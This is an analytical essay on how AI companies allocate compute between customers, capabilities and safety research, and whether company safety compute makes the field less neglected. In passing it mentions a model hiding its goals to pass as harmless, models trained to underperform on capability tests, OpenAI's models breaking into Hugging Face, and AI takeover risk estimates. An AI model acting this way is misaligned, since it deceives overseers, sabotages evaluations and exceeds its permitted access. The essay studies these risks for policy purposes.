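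The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, the customer share would jump to 95 percent at the end, and delaying that jump would be a large loss. Gan concludes that customers should then provide the safety compute. If customers could use only their original 45 percent, capabilities research should contribute as well. In that case, the best constant division is about 41 percent for capabilities, 14 for safety and 45 for customers, which gives a 54.8 percent chance of catastrophe and delays progress by just over a month. The two sources break even at a final customer share of 63.5 percent.

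Once customers have given up about 30 percent of the value of their services, taking another chip from them for safety research is a greater loss than taking it from capabilities research, however many chips customers could use later. Even under the original 11.5 percent limit, capabilities research is also the better source for a company that starts with more than 64 percent of its compute there, because taking one percentage point from such a large share delays progress less.

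Anthropic may be such a company. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the company should take its extra safety compute from capabilities research. However, the 73 percent includes spending on free users and on the company's internal use of its models, so the share for capabilities research could still be below 64 percent.

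### Which assumptions drive the answer

Gan took the main risk figures from Lifland and colleagues, who gave them "for the sake of example". They supposed that a full-speed transition would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that a good system of risk assessments could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China.

Gan interpreted the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that result. The model therefore rests on the assumption that a year of ordinary safety research would do a great deal of good. The fall from 75 to 51 percent largely follows from that assumption, so it is not independent evidence for it.

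| Assumption | Full speed | Constant 14.8% for safety | Best early schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| A year's pause would reduce the risk to 30% | 75% | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| A year's pause would reduce the risk to 50% | 75% | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| Full-speed risk is 25% | 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| Full-speed risk is 10% | 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The length of the transition matters even more. If a full-speed transition took 36 months and still carried a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the best early schedule would reduce that chance to 25 percent, because safety knowledge would have twice as long to build up.

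The main case assumes that danger ends when AI reaches the top level, on the theory that a very capable AI still under control could help align its successors. In Gan's alternative version, where danger continues afterwards, devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research depends less on these risk estimates. When Gan changed the mix of state and step risk, the timing of the hazard or the effect of the pause, the break-even customer share stayed between about 62 and 65 percent. The choice depends far more on how much customers value extra compute. If that value diminished faster than the square root implies, the compute should come from capabilities research in some cases where the main version would take it from customers.

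### Whether researchers could use that much compute

Nobody seems to have measured how much more compute safety researchers could use well. Gan assumes diminishing returns but chose the curve without data. If nine-tenths of safety learning, rather than half, needed no dedicated compute, raising safety's share of compute to 14.8 percent would speed up learning by only 7 percent.

A quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about 300,000 H100 equivalents, seven times the estimate for its safety work and about 7,400 for each of the 40 technical safety workers in the 2025 field count. Under Greenblatt's formula for combining staff and compute, seven times as much compute with the same staff would produce about 2.4 times as much progress, or 1.8 times as much with his lower compute exponent of 0.3.

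AI agents could do some of the safety research that there aren't enough people to do. So far they have done best on problems with a clear score. More chips for agents would help more with those problems than with deciding what to measure or telling whether a model that passes every test is safe.

A fixed minimum could also encourage waste. A company short of good ideas could meet a 25 percent requirement by running very large experiments that taught it little, and an auditor who checked only that it had published the results would have to accept them. Lifland and colleagues propose increasing the requirement gradually, which would help because companies could hire and train people as it rose. They recommend a pilot with a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

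### How companies could game the labels

Once the law requires companies to devote a share of their computing power to safety research, they have a reason to describe more of their work that way. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that companies will mislabel capabilities work as safety research or run computations outside their audited systems. Either could happen without deliberate lying, since teams under pressure tend to favour the interpretation that lets them continue. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they do neither.

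Publishing the research makes relabelling less attractive, but it could also make the research less useful. Safety researchers learn most about a frontier model by working with its actual training code, which the company wants to hide from competitors. If they had to publish everything, they might use older or simpler systems. Lifland and colleagues would let auditors approve exceptions, as long as the company still published any capabilities progress.

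Genuine safety research can advance capabilities too. Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25 percent of compute their plan sets aside for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capabilities research. This would double the effective amount of capabilities research under the plan. They would therefore measure the models' capabilities directly and tighten the limits if progress was too fast. Companies might respond by training models to do badly on the tests, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this.

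### What developers have supported

Leading AI developers have been more willing to support slower progress than a fixed share of compute for safety research. According to IFP, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have all suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies joined a White House accord on monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan notes that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is still the best-known promise of a specific share of compute.

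Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. But he also thinks they need to slow down. His outline for legislation has five parts:

- risk assessments
- outside testing and audits
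- independent evaluators inside companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- measures to pace the frontier

None of the five proposals would set a minimum share of compute for safety. For pacing, Amodei proposes "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would give a company a reason to spend more on safety, but the company would decide how much compute to use and could improve security or monitoring instead of doing research.

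Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, its safety teams should make better use of extra chips.

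The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay affects one large training run while other research continues.

Lifland is more enthusiastic about Amodei's proposed speed limit, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept that policy throughout the transition, he expects delays of about two and four weeks, respectively.

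### Whether a much longer slowdown is necessary

Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how close researchers are to knowing how to align a superintelligent system. If researchers need another decade, a quarter of a company's compute for 18 months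 is unlikely to be enough.

Gan's results do not cover a long slowdown, because he limits delays to 12 months. The model also assumes that ordinary safety research halves the risk every eight months. At a tenth of that productivity, halving it would take almost seven years. At that rate, however, slowing capabilities research modestly would be less useful than taking the same chips from customers, since state risk would keep building up while researchers learned little. A long slowdown helps most if companies stop while their existing models are not very dangerous.

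A constant limit on compute may not provide extra time at the levels of AI capability where it would be most useful. Lifland and colleagues found that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. They would prefer it later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with alignment. For this reason, in August they considered limits based on risk assessments the best long-term approach. By December, Lifland favoured caps on capabilities compute for the time being.

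A company that moves compute to customers or safety research can later use it for capabilities research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, under which countries would pause progress in AI software while building far more computing capacity. That capacity could support safety research, but if the agreement collapsed, it would make an intelligence explosion much faster. Lifland and colleagues accept that stored-up compute is a danger, though they think it matters less for a short slowdown in one country.

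## Whether company compute makes AI safety less neglected

If Anthropic's safety work receives compute worth about a billion dollars a year, AI safety has far more resources than its grants and staff lists show. A donor might conclude that the field no longer needs much outside help. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers spend heavily on compute for safety.
2. The work lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
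3. The spending will last.
4. It achieves what outside money and staff would otherwise have achieved.
5. Extra resources do less good as the combined total grows.

An extra outside dollar or researcher is therefore worth less than counts of grants and staff suggest.

The conclusion can be partly right even if some premises are only partly true. If half of the work is relevant to catastrophic risk, for example, half of the compute still counts. An analyst can therefore reduce the company total to account for doubts about relevance, durability and overlap with outside work.

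### What published estimates count

Most published estimates of the field's size leave out company compute. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) described the field by its funding, but acknowledged that other measures, such as types of output or the number of people working in it, might matter more.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which McAleese updated in January 2025, includes companies by estimating what the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, would cost if they were nonprofits. McAleese multiplied the number of safety staff by their average wage, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, compute and other expenses. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits' tax returns, which showed total expenses of 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. The resulting estimate was $32 million a year, with a range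 of $19 million to $54 million. Grants to the field came to $111.2 million in 2024.

McAleese thought the company estimate was probably too low because companies such as OpenAI presumably spend much more on compute than nonprofits do. Anthropic's safety compute alone may have cost about $770 million a year at the end of 2025, which is 24 times McAleese's figure for all four companies. His grant total includes $9.9 million that OpenAI gave to outside researchers, but none of the compute OpenAI used itself.

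Other estimates count people but not chips. McAleese's later *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that the field is neglected because only a few thousand people work on major AI risks. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

Even counts of safety staff inside companies vary widely. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four developers, including roughly 200 at OpenAI. McAleese counted 15 technical safety workers at OpenAI in 2025. Different definitions probably explain most of that gap. If Olson's 373 people earned an average of $300,000, their work would be worth $224 million a year under McAleese's doubling rule, seven times his own estimate.

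*A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* starts instead from how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide their funding. It treats their spending on safety, broadly defined, as an upper limit on what alignment research receives. This method could count compute, since company funding pays for the chips, but only if outsiders knew how the companies divided that funding.

### Whether developers spend heavily

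The evidence for heavy spending comes mainly from Anthropic's estimate for a single week, and other developers may devote very little compute to safety.

The total could still be large. Even a quarter of the estimated $1.44 billion a year for Anthropic's safety compute would be $360 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025. Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, and 6 percent of that is $246 million.

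Compute can also understate a company's effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not directly measure the company's overall commitment to it. An analyst who added only the chips to R would miss the salaries of the people using them.

### Safety work that serves products

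Companies have commercial reasons to do much of their safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways of using human feedback. Another 10 were about robustness (keeping a model reliable on unusual inputs), and 9 were about safety evaluations. All three kinds of work can also help a company sell its models, by making them more helpful, more dependable or easier to defend to a regulator.

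Some people expect commercial pressure to solve the problem by itself, because nobody would buy a household robot that tried to disempower its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that an advanced model might hide its goals well enough to pass for a harmless product. So a company could fix every fault its customers noticed and still leave the most dangerous ones in place.

But a profitable method can still prevent a catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues included only papers on making AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, so they considered all 80 relevant. A relevance discount of 0.5 is harsher, and would follow if the 50 papers on feedback, robustness and evaluations were each worth a fifth as much as the other 30, which include interpretability and work on power-seeking. That weighting is a judgement about papers, and the compute behind them could be divided quite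 differently.

### How long the compute will last

A company can withdraw compute from its safety team within a quarter. OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on a budget that managers reassessed every quarter, and the team's requests were not approved despite the 2023 pledge. Anthropic has similar freedom. In the stock-market filing that Gan quotes, the company calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" shared by customers, internal users and research teams. If companies published their allocations every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, outsiders would soon notice a cut but could not prevent it.

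Voluntary promises have a poor record. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that the largest had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first, with a C+. *Have we already lost?*, by one of the people who first proposed that companies make their scaling conditional on safety tests, concludes that commitments by individual companies are unlikely to hold. Many of the policies that followed Anthropic's were less strict or less specific.

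Growth in total compute spending can partly protect safety compute when safety's share falls. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending was growing faster than OpenAI's, which was tripling annually. At fourfold growth, Anthropic could cut safety's share from 6 to 1.5 percent over a year without spending less on safety compute.

Outside funding is also fragile, partly for the same reasons. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote in September that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10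 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of the main individual donors' wealth is tied to AI, so a crash could shrink both grants and company compute at the same time.

How much to discount company compute because it may not last depends on the decision. Suppose a donor cares about the next four years, and there is a 45 percent chance at the end of each year that the company withdraws the compute for good. On average, the field would have about half of the compute over those four years, so the discount factor would be about 0.5. With a 20 percent chance each year, it would be about 0.74. A donor making a one-year grant needs almost no discount, because this year's compute is already available and its results will remain after the company withdraws it.

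### Whether company work replaces outside work

Outsiders cannot choose which questions a company's chips are used to study, or run their own experiments on them. Much of outsiders' work is also work that a company cannot do for itself. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. More compute would not have made OpenAI's own inquiry independent. When METR studied Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR kept a right that an employee would not normally have, to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed.

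Company chips are also of little use for drafting laws, advising governments or training new people. About 500 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 staff count do non-technical work.

In technical research there is more overlap. Anyone can read a company's published results and use the tools it releases, and Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what companies are doing may waste money duplicating it. They identified three areas with few or no company papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives:

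- **Model organisms of misalignment:** building simple examples of deceptive or otherwise dangerous models, then testing safety methods on them.
- **Multi-agent safety:** preventing harm from interactions between AI systems.
- **Safety by design:** building systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs about how they will behave.

Their sample ends in July 2024, and companies have since worked on at least the first of these. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran experiments in which AI agents developed training methods against deception and other known failures.

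Some companies also give outsiders access to compute. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers working on open models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that sum would rent about 18,000 hours, two-fifths of what Gemma Scope needed. Recipients can choose their own questions, but the credits do not give them access to another developer's private model.

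A substitution discount of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the field as a whole. About 55 percent of the field's staff do technical work, so the discount would be right if company compute replaced about 55 percent of that work and none of the non-technical work. For a particular project, the right discount could be close to zero or close to one.

#### Different effects inside and outside a company

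More compute makes a company's own safety researchers more productive, because researchers and compute are complements. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling a team's compute raises its output by 37 percent. An independent researcher without access to that compute produces no more than before.

Suppose company teams and outside teams each produce half of the field's progress, and their results add together. If the companies double their safety compute, total progress rises by 18 percent. With logarithmic returns, each unit of progress is then worth about 15 percent less, so an outside researcher's work loses about 15 percent of its value. A company researcher's work becomes about 15 percent more valuable, because the researcher's higher output outweighs the drop in value per unit.

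Company compute doesn't reduce the value of an outsider's work on something the companies ignore, and can even increase it. For example, an independent researcher might develop a training method cheaply on a small open model and persuade a company to test it on a frontier model. The method is more useful if the company has spare chips for the test.

### Diminishing returns to a combined total

Adding the dollar value of company chips to grant money assumes that both go toward the same set of opportunities. But researchers who need a private model's weights have different opportunities from policy staff in Washington. Companies may have already run many of the easiest interpretability experiments on their chips without reducing the amount of easy policy work left to do.

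Returns may also diminish more slowly than the k/R formula implies. If R rises from $200 million to $920 million, the value of the next dollar falls to 22 percent of its former level under k/R, but only to 56 percent under the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy applied to GiveWell in 2021. Nobody has measured which curve fits AI safety.

Still, additional research probably becomes less valuable where company and outside researchers work on the same questions. A foundation should expect to learn less from funding the fiftieth study of human feedback than from funding the fifth. This supports a narrower argument, that company compute makes particular lines of research, rather than AI safety as a whole, less neglected.

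### Absolute amounts and the ratio to capabilities research

Capabilities spending is growing as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If safety research kept a constant share, compute spending on safety and on everything else would both triple.

On one view, only the absolute amount of compute for safety research matters. Safety is a set of problems, and researchers learn the same thing from an experiment whatever other teams are doing, so the field becomes less neglected whenever its resources grow.

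The other view is that safety research has to keep up with capabilities. More capable models raise the stakes and may fail in new ways, so researchers have to repeat old tests and invent new ones. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If this view is right, the ratio of safety to capabilities research is a better measure of neglect.

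Safety research at a company can become less neglected on one view and more neglected on the other. Suppose the company's research compute grows fourfold in a year while safety's share falls from 6 to 3 percent. Safety research has twice as much compute as before, so it is less neglected in absolute terms. But the company now uses about 32 units of compute on other research for each unit it uses on safety, up from about 16, so safety is more neglected relative to capabilities.

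Gan's model is a strong version of the ratio view. In it, extra chips speed up safety research only if safety's share of compute rises, while capabilities research speeds up even at a constant share. This seems too pessimistic for research on a fixed set of models, where twice as many chips allow twice as many experiments. It is more plausible for tests on the newest model, if each new generation needs more compute to study.

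The k/R formula can accommodate both views. R is still the absolute amount of resources, while growth in capabilities affects k, which includes how much good a solution would do. If the stakes grow as fast as the resources, k/R stays constant and the next dollar does as much good as it did a year ago, but if they grow more slowly, it does less. The ratio of safety to capabilities resources is useful for judging whether safety research is falling behind, but dividing by it as well as raising k would count the growth in capabilities twice.

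### An illustration with three discounts

The following example uses round, illustrative numbers. Outside funders spend $200 million a year on AI safety, and companies use $720 million of compute for safety research. The discounts are 0.5 for relevance, 0.5 for durability and 0.3 for substitution. Together they reduce the company total to $54 million:

$720 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = $54 million

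R is then $254 million. An extra outside dollar is worth 200/254, or about 79 percent, of what it would be worth if companies contributed nothing. Counting company compute in full would reduce that share to about 22 percent.

| Treatment of company compute | Amount added to R | Value of an extra outside dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | $0 | 100% |
| All three discounts | $54 million | 79% |
| No relevance discount | $108 million | 65% |
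| No durability discount | $108 million | 65% |
| No substitution discount | $180 million | 53% |
| No discounts | $720 million | 22% |

Substitution matters most in this example because its discount is the furthest from 1. The same proportional error in any of the three discounts would have the same effect. Doubling any one of them, for example, would add $108 million to R and reduce the value of the outside dollar to 65 percent. But substitution varies most between decisions, because the overlap between company and outside work depends on what the outsider plans to do, while the relevance of company work is the same for everyone.

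Multiplying the discounts assumes that they are independent, but they may not be, because a company is more likely to keep funding safety work that improves its products. If only 30 percent of the catastrophe-related compute lasted, instead of half, the amount added to R would fall to $32 million and the outside dollar would keep 86 percent of its value.

Recent estimates give almost the same result. If Anthropic's safety compute is worth $1.44 billion a year and the two largest funders gave $385 million, an outside dollar keeps 78 percent of its value with the three discounts and 21 percent without them. These figures combine 2026 compute with 2025 grants and leave out other developers' compute. If the industry's total were twice Anthropic's, the 78 percent would fall to 64 percent.

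### Implications for donors and researchers

On these assumptions, company compute gives a donor little reason to abandon AI safety. 80,000 Hours' scoring system lowers a problem's neglectedness score by two points for each tenfold increase in resources, so the discounted compute lowers AI safety's score by only 0.2 points. Counting all of the compute would lower it by 1.3 points, enough to change the ranking of two causes with similar scores.

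The choice of project matters more. A funder of human feedback research on open models might expect an overlap of 0.8 with company work, so an extra dollar would keep 58 percent of its value. An independent audit might have an overlap of only 0.05, so the dollar would keep 96 percent. On neglectedness alone, the audit is about 1.7 times as attractive, though the feedback project could still be better if it is more likely to succeed.

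A developer's chips are partly a reason for a researcher to join it. Anthropic may have had about 1,100 H100 equivalents for each technical safety worker in the 2025 count, so a good experimenter could run studies there that would be impossible elsewhere. But if the field's progress adds up to one total with logarithmic returns, and companies provide nearly all of that progress, the extra output does no more than offset the lower value of each result. The researcher would also have to work on questions the company approves of, and if they declined the job, the company might hire someone almost as good.

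Influence over how compute is allocated could be worth more than the research itself. If Anthropic spent $40 billion a year and 60 percent went to research, a manager who persuaded it to raise safety's share of research spending from 6 to 6.1 percent would add $24 million of compute a year, or $6 million after the relevance and durability discounts. The substitution discount doesn't apply because it measures overlap with outside work, not usefulness. Few employees have such influence, and they can lose it quickly, as OpenAI's safety team did after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

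An independent researcher should be most wary of running a small version of an experiment that a company is about to run on a large scale. Better choices include questions that companies avoid, work that people would not trust a developer to do, and cheap experiments whose results a company could later test on its own models. Delaney and colleagues think academics are well suited to interpretability because improving the techniques does not require the largest models. But it was also the second most common subject of company papers, so an independent researcher would need to find a part of it that companies are not studying.
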